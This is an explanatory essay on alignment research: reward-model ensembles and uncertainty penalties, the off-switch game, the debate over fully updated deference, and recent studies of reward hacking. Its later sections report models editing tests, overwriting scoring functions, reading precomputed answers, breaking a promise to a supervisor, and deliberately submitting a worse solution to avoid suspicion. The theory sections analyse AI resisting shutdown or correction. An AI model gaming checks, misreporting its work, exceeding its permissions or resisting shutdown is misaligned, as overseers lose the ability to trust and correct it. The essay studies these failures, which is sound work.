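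The assistant also helped real people, who rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human expert and 4.0 for the expert in person. They needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant often removed the others. It treated a correction as evidence about the whole plan, which is how Armstrong wanted a cleaning robot to treat a rule about white vases. How such an assistant responds to correction once it is nearly certain of the goal is a separate question.

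### What a language model's knowledge adds

Developers train language models on vast amounts of text in which people describe what they want, what they regret and why. Armstrong and Mindermann noted that people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, so they must share some normative assumptions. A language model can learn many of these assumptions from text. It can predict, for example, that someone who asks for a clean floor doesn't want a broken vase, even if V never mentions vases. Such predictions provide information about the gap, so a designer no longer has to write it all down.

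The theorem still applies because writing is also behaviour. A planner that made people write the opposite of what they want would fit the same text. Someone has to decide that the system should take most statements at face value, but that assumption is much easier to write down than a theory of every human bias. The assumption helps less when people contradict themselves or have no settled view. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values. A model may also predict correctly what people want without acting on it.

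Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how developers could use this knowledge to train an assistant. One language model would play a person with a task described in words, and the assistant would try to help without seeing the description. A second model would see the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task, so fooling the simulated person would bring the assistant little reward. But the judge's score would be another proxy, and training would reward the assistant for exploiting the judge's mistakes.

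### Can reward models detect their own errors?

A single reward model usually gives no sign that its score is unreliable. If several models disagree about an answer, at least one of them must be wrong. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Helping or Herding?* whether using such a group, called an ensemble, prevents reward hacking. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. They repeated this for three model sizes and three tasks.

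The 25 reward models in each set were almost equally accurate on familiar data. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models predicted people's choices 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. But when two of them with different initial training each picked the best of 16 new summaries, they agreed only 40% of the time.

The next table shows how often the best of 64 summaries beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model. Each ensemble had five members and used their average score.

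| Size of each reward model | Single model | Ensemble with shared initial training | Ensemble with separate initial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Ensembles helped at every size, especially when their members had less in common. Penalising disagreement added little. With the largest models, subtracting the standard deviation of the scores gave 89.5%, compared with 90.0% for a plain average. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from averaging out unrelated errors.

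Reinforcement learning also exposed errors that the ensemble members shared. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when they were rewarded for quality, and became shorter and contained fewer numbers when they were rewarded for factual accuracy. All the members rewarded these changes, so comparing their scores did not reveal the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

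*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* includes a theorem that explains this pattern. As an ensemble grows, the result of training on its average score approaches the result of training on U only if the members' errors average zero. Otherwise it approaches the result of training on their shared bias. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single model then has a typical error of 1.41, and the average of five has a typical error of 1.10. Adding more models can't bring the error below 1, and the shared part never shows up as disagreement among the models.

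Developers also have to decide how much to deduct for the disagreement they can see. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived several existing rules from one formula,

corrected score = −β log E[exp(−V/β)],

where the average runs over the possible scores for an answer. In the simplest version, β is also the strength of the KL penalty. A very large β gives the average score and a very small one gives the lowest. If the scores follow a bell curve, the correction term is W′ = −σ²/2β, where σ² is their variance.

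Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 4 and the other two give it 0, for an average of 3.2. The formula gives about 3.1 when β is 10, 1.5 when it is 1, and 0.3 when it is 0.2. The bell-curve version is a poor approximation in the last case because it gives −3.2, lower than any of the models' scores. The bell-curve version also requires an accurate variance, and a variance estimate from five models has a typical error of about 71%. Hahami and colleagues stress that the correction is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate behind it.

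Recent methods try to improve that estimate. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, distinguishes ambiguity in people's judgements from the reward model's uncertainty. More data can reduce the model's uncertainty, but people may still disagree. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) discounted rewards using both, and reported up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in decision-making and simulated control tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) applies a related idea to language models, calibrating the uncertainty of each score and adjusting the score's influence on training accordingly. This reduced reward hacking in experiments with three preference datasets.

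Both kinds of uncertainty can miss an error that every model makes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead penalises answers unlike those the language model typically gives, so it can catch a shared error even when the models agree. But the penalty would also discourage unusual answers that are exceptionally good.

Comparisons of these methods are also fairly new. *RewardUQ* (2026) tested common ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the model's size and starting point mattered most. It recommends starting from a model already tuned to judge answers, which most earlier work didn't do. The comparison measures accuracy and calibration against recorded human preferences, so a reward model could do well and still reproduce the mistakes in those preferences.

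## Does an AI that estimates its own correction stay open to human correction?

A designer who leaves W′ to the AI still has to write the rule for what counts as evidence about U. In inverse reward design, for example, the rule describes how designers choose rewards. This rule defines a goal, the formal target T. The AI uses its current best estimate of T in place of the proxy V.

The designer hopes that T is the same as U. If it isn't, people may need to stop the AI and rewrite the rule, so the AI has to let them. An AI that knows it may be wrong about people's goals seems to have a reason to do this. Yudkowsky's side, at MIRI, has long disagreed with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) about whether that reason survives as the AI learns more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded CHAI at the University of California, Berkeley.

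### Learning brings the AI closer to T, not to U

The gap between U and V now has two parts:

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V).

Yudkowsky argues in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* that learning shrinks only the second part. The AI's evidence is about T, because the designer's rule determines what the evidence means. As the AI becomes more capable, it estimates T more accurately and finds outcomes that score higher on T. These tend to include the outcomes where T is furthest above U, just as a system that maximises V + W′ tends to find the mistakes in a handwritten correction.

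A risk-averse AI might avoid such outcomes while it is unsure what T implies about them. But this protects people only if the AI is unsure about the outcomes where T is wrong, and stays unsure.

In Arbital's example, the designers define human values by a formula that refers to human brains. A young AI knows little about brains, so it treats what people say and do as evidence about the values the formula defines. If someone warns it that killing the housecat is bad, it listens. Later, the AI scans a brain in molecular detail and works out exactly what the formula implies, which is that it should feed people heroin. When people shout at it to stop, it learns nothing new, because it already knows everything about brains that the formula depends on.

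T favoured heroin from the beginning. The young AI behaved well because it hadn't yet learned this, and designers who tested it then would have seen it respond to every objection.

### The off-switch game

The case for uncertainty rests on a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). An AI's goal is to maximise U for a person, but it is uncertain what an action is worth to her. It can act without asking her, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which is worth zero.

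Suppose an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. If the AI acts without asking, the expected value is 0. If it defers to a person who permits the action only when it is good, it gets 10 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 5. The AI therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch, even though nobody has told it to value obedience.

The advantage shrinks as the AI becomes more confident or the person becomes less reliable. In the last column of the next table, the person makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

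| AI's confidence that the action is good | Acting without asking | Deferring to a perfect person | Deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

If the AI's confidence is p, with p at least one half, and the person errs with probability e, deferring is worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 20p − 10. The advantage of deferring is 10(1 − p − e), so the AI defers only if the person is less likely to err than the AI is to be wrong about the action.

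Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a similar formula for an AI whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of deferring is

σ²r − |μ|c,

where r measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the action's value, and c is the probability that she overrules the AI's best guess. With a perfect person and a mean of 1, the advantage is about 0.08 when σ is 1. Doubling σ raises it to about 0.40, and halving σ cuts it to about 0.004. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the analysis to any distribution of beliefs and human errors, and found that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

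An AI should sometimes refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. In their simulations, the AI created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to defer but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from.

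### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn about U, the action's value, only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that an AI with another source of information might disable its off switch, learn from that source and then decide. In the example with even odds, an AI that could discover U by itself would expect 5. It would expect the same from deferring to a person who never errs, but only 4.5 from deferring to one who errs 5% of the time.

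MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The AI defers because people know something it doesn't, so once it has learned what they know, it has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI with three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The AI rules out blue paperclips and considers the other two theories equally likely.

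Suppose that fully satisfying the correct theory is worth 100 and satisfying the other is worth nothing. Suppose also that people left to pursue their own goals would achieve 60 by the AI's standard, whichever theory is correct.

| What the AI does next | Expected score on T |
|---|---|
| Makes red paperclips | 50 |
| Makes half of each | 50 |
| Lets people shut it down | 60 |
| Resists shutdown, finds out which theory is correct, then acts | 100 |

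Shutting down is worth more to the AI than guessing which theory of what people want is right, and the gap grows with more theories. With a thousand equally likely theories, a guess is worth 0.1. But resisting shutdown and learning first is still worth 100, minus whatever value is lost by resisting and doing the research. None of the theories is what people want, so people would be in trouble whichever one the AI settled on.

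The AI can become hard to stop before it finishes learning. If it can predict that it will learn what it needs, it has a reason to protect its future self from shutdown.

A designer could try to prevent this by choosing a T that the AI can never fully resolve. But if no observation can reduce the remaining uncertainty, people's protests can't reduce it either. The AI will then maximise the average over the remaining possibilities, as it would maximise a fixed goal. If people's behaviour can reduce the uncertainty, the AI can learn from that behaviour and the original problem returns.

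Strong risk aversion might make the AI avoid anything that could be bad under some theory. Arbital warns that enough caution to cover every error in T might stop the AI from acting at all. The programmers might then switch the caution off in cases that seemed safe, and the AI could exploit any mistake in their definition of "safe".

Changing the AI's model of people doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that assumes people know their goals and can communicate them will expect a complete description, which nobody can write. An AI that learns by watching people has a reason to put them in revealing situations, such as real moral dilemmas. An AI that believes people discover their values over time may keep them alive as instruments for measuring morality. An AI that can examine people's brains directly may not need to watch them at all. In each case, the AI treats people as sources of information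 and depends on its designers having told it correctly how to interpret that information.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes a different kind of doubt that designers would like an AI to have. The AI would suspect that its formula for learning from people was itself mistaken, in a way it couldn't handle by adding another hypothesis and averaging over all of them. It would therefore let its programmers examine and change it, instead of predicting their correction and applying it itself. Nobody has turned this idea into a precise design.

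### When the AI's model is wrong

The heroin example requires a very advanced AI, but a programming error can produce the same failure in a simple one. Carey (2017) showed this with a series of small games in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early form of the assistance game. The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. In 10% of games, a sign error makes the AI value the −50 outcome at +54.

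The error and the bad outcome occur together in 5% of games. The AI then takes the risky action, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other 95% of games can add at most 1.9, so the person loses on average whatever she does. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI estimates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than shutting down, so it would take the risky action whatever it learned from the command.

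Carey then hard-coded the AI to obey the shutdown command. The person can now ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI does something else, which gives her an average of 0.9. But this works only if the AI can't avoid the situation in which it receives the command. If there is a detour, the faulty AI takes it. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Compensating it for exactly what it expects to lose works if the detour is slightly less rewarding than the direct route, but fails if the detour is slightly more rewarding.

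The theorems about deference assume that the AI has the right beliefs about U given its evidence. An off switch is most useful when that assumption fails. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The AI would also need a reason not to remove the module, and none of the reward schemes in the games reliably provided one.

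Other researchers have since tried to separate deference from the AI's beliefs about U. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for modifying any goal so that an AI pursuing it will accept updates, and extends the method to new agents the AI creates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adds separate utility functions for safety, including a penalty that protects the off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's proposal for an AI that has no preference between longer and shorter futures. Such an AI would not need to be uncertain about its objective. If these methods work, an error in T need not make an AI resist shutdown, though the error would still do harm until someone noticed it.

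An AI may also bypass a person when its beliefs are accurate, because each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI has code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system she is running, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero.

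| Operating system | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the person does best to permit the code only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs older code immediately and asks only about newer code. The AI therefore bypasses its off switch half the time, although the person is perfectly rational and shares the AI's goal.

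The AI can always defer to the person without loss if she knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. But Garber and colleagues found cases where neither condition holds and giving the person more information, or the AI less, makes the AI defer less often.

### Does an uncertain AI want to learn?

The result for a perfect person also depends on how the AI makes decisions. It resembles Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that the theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

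Both conditions can fail. Under some decision rules that give special weight to the worst case, an agent can prefer to avoid information that might mislead it. Designers may want an AI to be cautious about worst cases, as with the risk-averse robot in Lavaland. Exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable, so a real AI would have to approximate it. An AI that knew its updating might go wrong could sometimes rationally refuse free information.

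Neth's second objection applies even if the AI satisfies Good's conditions. An assistant named Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. On average, booking without asking is worth 40, and asking Alice first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%.

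Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer, provided it could ignore her. With ε at 2%, it would book the hotel whatever she said. Good's theorem therefore gives an AI a reason to learn from people, but not a reason to obey them.

Rob stops asking once ε exceeds 1.2%, but just above that threshold it would lose very little by asking. At ε = 2%, asking is worth 39.68, only 0.32 less than booking, so a small additional reason to defer would change its decision. For a hotel, it hardly matters who decides. Neth is more worried about irreversible actions, such as a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A confident AI might carry out the plan without asking, and whether its confidence is reasonable depends on the prior its designers gave it. The off-switch game was meant to work without designers having to get such details right.

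Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that an AI will defer. A proof needs strong assumptions about the AI that real systems may not meet, while weaker assumptions cover more systems but prove little. This is an objection to guarantees of deference, and doesn't show that AIs will usually refuse to defer. But Neth argues that misleading signals are common enough that refusals wouldn't be rare.

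### Russell's reply

CHAI's researchers don't think an AI should always obey. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell in which an AI can serve an imperfectly rational person better by acting on the person's underlying preferences than by following literal orders. Similarly, caring parents don't do whatever their toddler demands in a fit of anger. On this view, an AI with the right T does nothing wrong when it overrules a mistaken order.

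Astral Codex Ten published Russell's responses to MIRI's argument, along with Yudkowsky's answers. Russell objected that the paperclip example gives the AI a prior that rules out the true goal. He argued that an AI with a broad prior would converge on U gradually, and would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more while it was learning.

Waiting and observing is also an action the AI could propose. Russell argued that if the AI isn't certain people would allow this, the off-switch game gives it a reason to ask. If observing is guaranteed to stay harmless, there is nothing to worry about. This reply works while people's answers still carry information about T. In MIRI's example, however, the AI already expects people to object, and expects to score higher on T by ignoring them.

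A long future also gives the AI a reason to be patient. If it expects to have a billion years to act, a thousand years of study takes only a millionth of that time. That is worthwhile if the study has more than a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of what follows. An AI that reasons like this would resolve its doubts about T before doing anything drastic. But if the evidence leads it to the wrong goal, more study only makes it more confident in that goal.

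Yudkowsky replied that the AI stops listening to humans once it expects no further evidence to be worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain which goal is right. It then maximises the average of the goals it still considers possible. With any learning rule people currently know how to state, he expects this average to be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

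Russell thought that designing a rule for learning U was real progress, even if the designer still had to get the rule right. He compared it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can do this in their head, but people can write an algorithm and prove that it works. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. He objected that correction would be needed only if the rule was bad, and an AI with a bad rule wouldn't accept it.

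Russell and Yudkowsky agree that an AI with a fixed, mistaken goal has a reason to resist shutdown, and that one that had learned the intended goal U perfectly wouldn't need an off switch. According to Astral Codex Ten, they mainly disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of U that nobody can correct. Russell thinks a sufficiently broad prior would prevent this, while Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to write such a prior.

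They also disagree about how much value a small error would lose. Russell argued that if the prior excluded U but included a goal that secured 99.9% of its value, people would still be far better off than they would be through their own efforts. That's true, but it measures the error by the value lost. A designer sees only how two descriptions of a goal differ, and using a description that is right about everything except the need for conscious minds could lose nearly all the value.

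The argument from fully updated deference seems sound. Uncertainty can make an AI cautious while it learns, but it can't replace a good T. However, the argument doesn't show that a good T is impossible. A temporary reason to defer could still be valuable if people used the time to find and fix mistakes.

One way to make T more forgiving is to include people's preferences about how the AI behaves, as well as about outcomes. An AI can easily learn that people would rather correct it than have it take them apart to discover what the correction would have been. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) develops a related model, in which people send the AI a shutdown instruction along with their preferences over its actions. The model requires people's preferences about shutdown to be independent of their other preferences. The AI could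 then learn that people want it to stop without having to infer that its current plan is bad, though it must still interpret the instruction correctly.

### When is an imperfect AI worth using?

People routinely delegate to others who don't fully share their goals, such as financial advisers who charge high fees. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether it makes sense to delegate to an AI depends on how closely its goals match the person's, how accurate its beliefs are, and which problems and options it has access to (its "reach").

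Delegating every possible decision to an AI provably requires near-perfect alignment. If a person would prefer one action to another after learning exactly what the AI believes and values, the AI must prefer it too. Otherwise there is some decision she would rather make herself.

Delegating a particular kind of decision is less demanding. In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Always opening it gives her an average of 2. Bob can rule out one of the two wrong values before deciding. If he shared her goals, delegating to him would raise her average to about 2.3. But Bob values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, with equal odds, so delegating to him gives her an average of about 1.9. The harm from his misalignment outweighs the benefit of his information, so she should decide for herself.

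Delegation can be worthwhile when the delegate has access to more options. In another example, Alice can access three boxes with expected values of 2, 0 and −1.67, while Bob can access those and two others worth 2.5 and 5. They share the same goals and beliefs, and leave a box closed if they expect it to lose money. If each available box is equally likely to come up, Alice averages about 0.7 alone and 1.9 with Bob. She would still benefit if Bob kept 1 for himself each time. But an AI with more options also has more ways to do harm, which can make delegation worse.

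To use this model, Alice needs some idea of how misaligned Bob is and what he might do. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that she could learn this by delegating repeatedly and comparing the results, but they note that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. The model also assumes that Alice decides what to delegate. If an AI resists shutdown, she may not be able to take back a decision she has delegated, and limited delegation can become universal delegation, which requires near-perfect alignment.

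## Do today's models act on what they know about the intended goal?

Most of the theory of correction terms describes an agent that has an objective, V or V + W′, and chooses whatever scores highest on it. Developers instead train a language model by rewarding answers that score well on a proxy V, and the model may learn to pursue V, the intended goal U, or something else that tended to accompany high scores. Even if the model could infer the gap W from its knowledge of people, it would correct for the gap only if training had also led it to do so.

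### Does training on a reward make a model pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that care mainly about reward. The training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network, strengthening the computations that led to the reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is processing rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens the habit of noticing rubbish and throwing it away. The robot may later learn that the button drives its training. But its past rewards never strengthened thoughts about the button, and if it pressed the button itself, the training would turn it into a robot that no longer cleared rubbish.

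A common reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. TurnTrout objects that by the same argument people should want genetic fitness, since evolution selected for it, yet they mostly want other things. Selecting for reward also selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in training, then agents that seek reward, the goal or red objects do equally well.

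Exploits can therefore spread without the model thinking about reward. Suppose a coding model's honest attempts at hard problems pass the tests 20% of the time. One attempt in a hundred uses an exploit, which passes 95% of the time. If developers repeatedly train the next version to imitate the attempts that passed, each round multiplies the odds of an exploit by 4.75. The share of attempts that use it rises from 1% to about 5%, then 19%, 52% and 84%.

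*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless real case. OpenAI used a reward model to give a language model a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then trained further models on some of those answers, and several began mentioning goblins excessively. This behavior looks much more like a habit left over from training than a plan to earn reward.

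The 2022 essay also relied on the claim that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so training can't strengthen its thoughts about it. This is wrong for language models, which have already been trained on text about rewards, graders and AI systems that pursue reward. TurnTrout withdrew the claim in a later reply, and now considers it more likely than in 2022 that a model could come to optimise reward. The type of training algorithm doesn't determine whether a model will do so, because an algorithm that does no planning can still produce a network that plans.

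In the later reply, TurnTrout defends the essay's main conclusion by separating two behaviours that people call reward hacking. In specification gaming, a model completes a task in an unintended way, for example by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A reward optimiser would pursue the reward signal for its own sake, even if the task went undone. TurnTrout argues that nearly all the reward hacking seen in language models has been specification gaming. When Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

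Between these two possibilities, a model might leave the reward function alone but still do whatever it believes the grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores its work. This is hard to detect because the model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never described how AI models responded to these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If both copies write in the style they believe the grader prefers, the model is acting on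 its beliefs about the grader.

They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model became more likely during training to side with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less.

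One test measured honesty, which has higher stakes than coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The next table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and OpenAI's leaders want honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and OpenAI's leaders want the task finished |
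|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly chose what the grader favored, whether that meant lying or keeping its word. A second test, about falsifying reports, had similar results.

These results weaken the case that models rarely care about reward, but they don't refute TurnTrout's prediction, which would fail only if ordinary training produced a model that reliably chose reward over finishing the task and tried to influence the reward signal itself. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses it to get something else. The rise was clear on short coding problems and the promise test, but mixed on two other tests. The models also sometimes failed to recall the invented preferences. In one printed example, the model remembered what the grader liked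 but not what OpenAI's leaders liked, so forgetting may explain some of the apparent disloyalty.

If a model does optimize for what the grader rewards, adding the correction term W′ to the reward changes its behaviour only where it expects a grader to apply W′. Where it expects no grader, or one that it can fool, it has no incentive to use its information about U.

### Can a model tell that it is cheating?

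Older AI systems that hacked their rewards could not have known what their designers intended. One that drove a boat in circles to collect points, for example, had no concept of a race. Language models usually have the relevant concepts, so researchers can ask them what the intended goal is.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes tests of o3 and other models by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. On one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already calculated, and returned that. It also disabled the step that made the timing accurate. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

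The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually did it in every run of one of those tasks. METR suggests the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function, though the tasks were also harder.

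METR then asked o3 whether its actions matched the user's intention. For one plan, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, but on some other tasks it reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted. People who attempted the same tasks were paid for high scores, so they also had a reason to cheat, but METR knows of only one who did so in a comparable way.

Results from AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, make it harder to assume that models always know the intended goal. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates for five models on cybersecurity tasks, ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which had 475 runs. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they didn't consistently acknowledge it, and they called it wrong less than half the time. They often described the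 action as allowed, which may sometimes have been an honest misunderstanding, since it can be unclear which break-ins are allowed when the task is to break into things.

A model's answer to such a question is also weak evidence about why it acted. The answer shows that the model can classify the action correctly when asked, but the model may not have considered the question while it was working. In 72% of the reward hacking episodes in Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the exploit, often presenting it as legitimate problem-solving. So models frequently consider the exploit before using it, but they may describe it to themselves in favourable terms.

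Sometimes a model's reasoning leaves little doubt that it knew it was departing from the intended goal. Højmark and colleagues cite an example from the system card, a report published alongside a model, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, and it deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

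### Does it help to state the intention?

If models cheated mainly because they misunderstood the task, a clear instruction should stop them. METR tested this on a task about speeding up a training program. It ran o3 20 times with each version of the prompt and counted the runs in which the model's first response described a plan to hack. Rogero reproduces the results.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to reward hack |
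|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs per prompt, the differences are too small to show that any instruction helped or backfired, but a large benefit is unlikely. If an instruction had halved the rate to 40%, the chance of seeing 70% or more would have been less than 1%.

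Another approach is to give models tasks that nobody can complete honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in two existing coding benchmarks so that they contradict the written instructions. In one task, the instructions imply that a function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test requires 3. A model can pass only by violating the instructions, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. The "one-off" version makes a single expected value wrong, while the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts a correct one.

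The eight models tested included GPT-5, o3, three Claude models and the open model Qwen3-Coder. Among tasks that involved repairing large software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on 2.9% of the one-off tasks that required only a single function. Some models edited the tests, despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test, counted how often the test had called it so that it could return two different answers for the same input, or returned an object that compared as equal to everything.

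The single-function tasks also showed how much the prompt's wording matters. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the conflicting version, and all four forbade changing the tests.

| What the prompt asks for | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the specification and pass all the tests | Above 85% | Above 85% |
| Follow the specification | Above 85% | Above 85% |
| If a test contradicts the specification, stop and explain, and don't shape the code to pass it | 1% | 33% |

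The remaining prompt, which isn't in the table, asked the model to point out flawed tests and told it that a correct program mattered more than passing them. The choice of prompt did not significantly affect performance on the original, solvable tasks.

The loosest prompt told models to pass all the tests, so a model could claim to be obeying an instruction. But the rate stayed above 85% when that instruction was removed, even though the only remaining goal was to follow the specification. The models already had the information they needed to see that the test was wrong. The strict prompt added an instruction for what to do when the test and the specification disagreed.

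On large software projects, the strict prompt did much less. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting tasks with it and 66% with a looser one, while Claude Opus 4.1 went from 50% to 55%. Letting a model end the task by flagging it for a person helped more. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. This option told the models almost nothing new about what the program should do, so its large effect suggests that they had been cheating largely because they had learned to keep going until something passed.

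More recent models still respond only partly to instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% without a warning to 8.5% with a prompt that listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, but four models cheated more when warned. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the test's infrastructure, much as the AI in Arbital's example switched to another drug each time one was forbidden.

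Explicitly rejecting a cheat may not be enough to stop agents from copying it either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents built on six frontier models could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew only that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. When it contained a cheat labelled as accepted, nearly all copied it. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. The agents could see from the label that the people running the task didn't want the cheat, but the label influenced them less than the example did.

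The experience also carried over to new work. All the agents were then given a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. This makes it hard to think of a model as having one fixed attitude to the intended goal, because the same model can cheat rarely or most of the time, depending on what it has recently seen others do.

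### Why do the rates differ so much between models?

The most recent comparison comes from the security startup Gray Swan, which launched a public record of its safety tests in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents running 20 different models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent shouldn't. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

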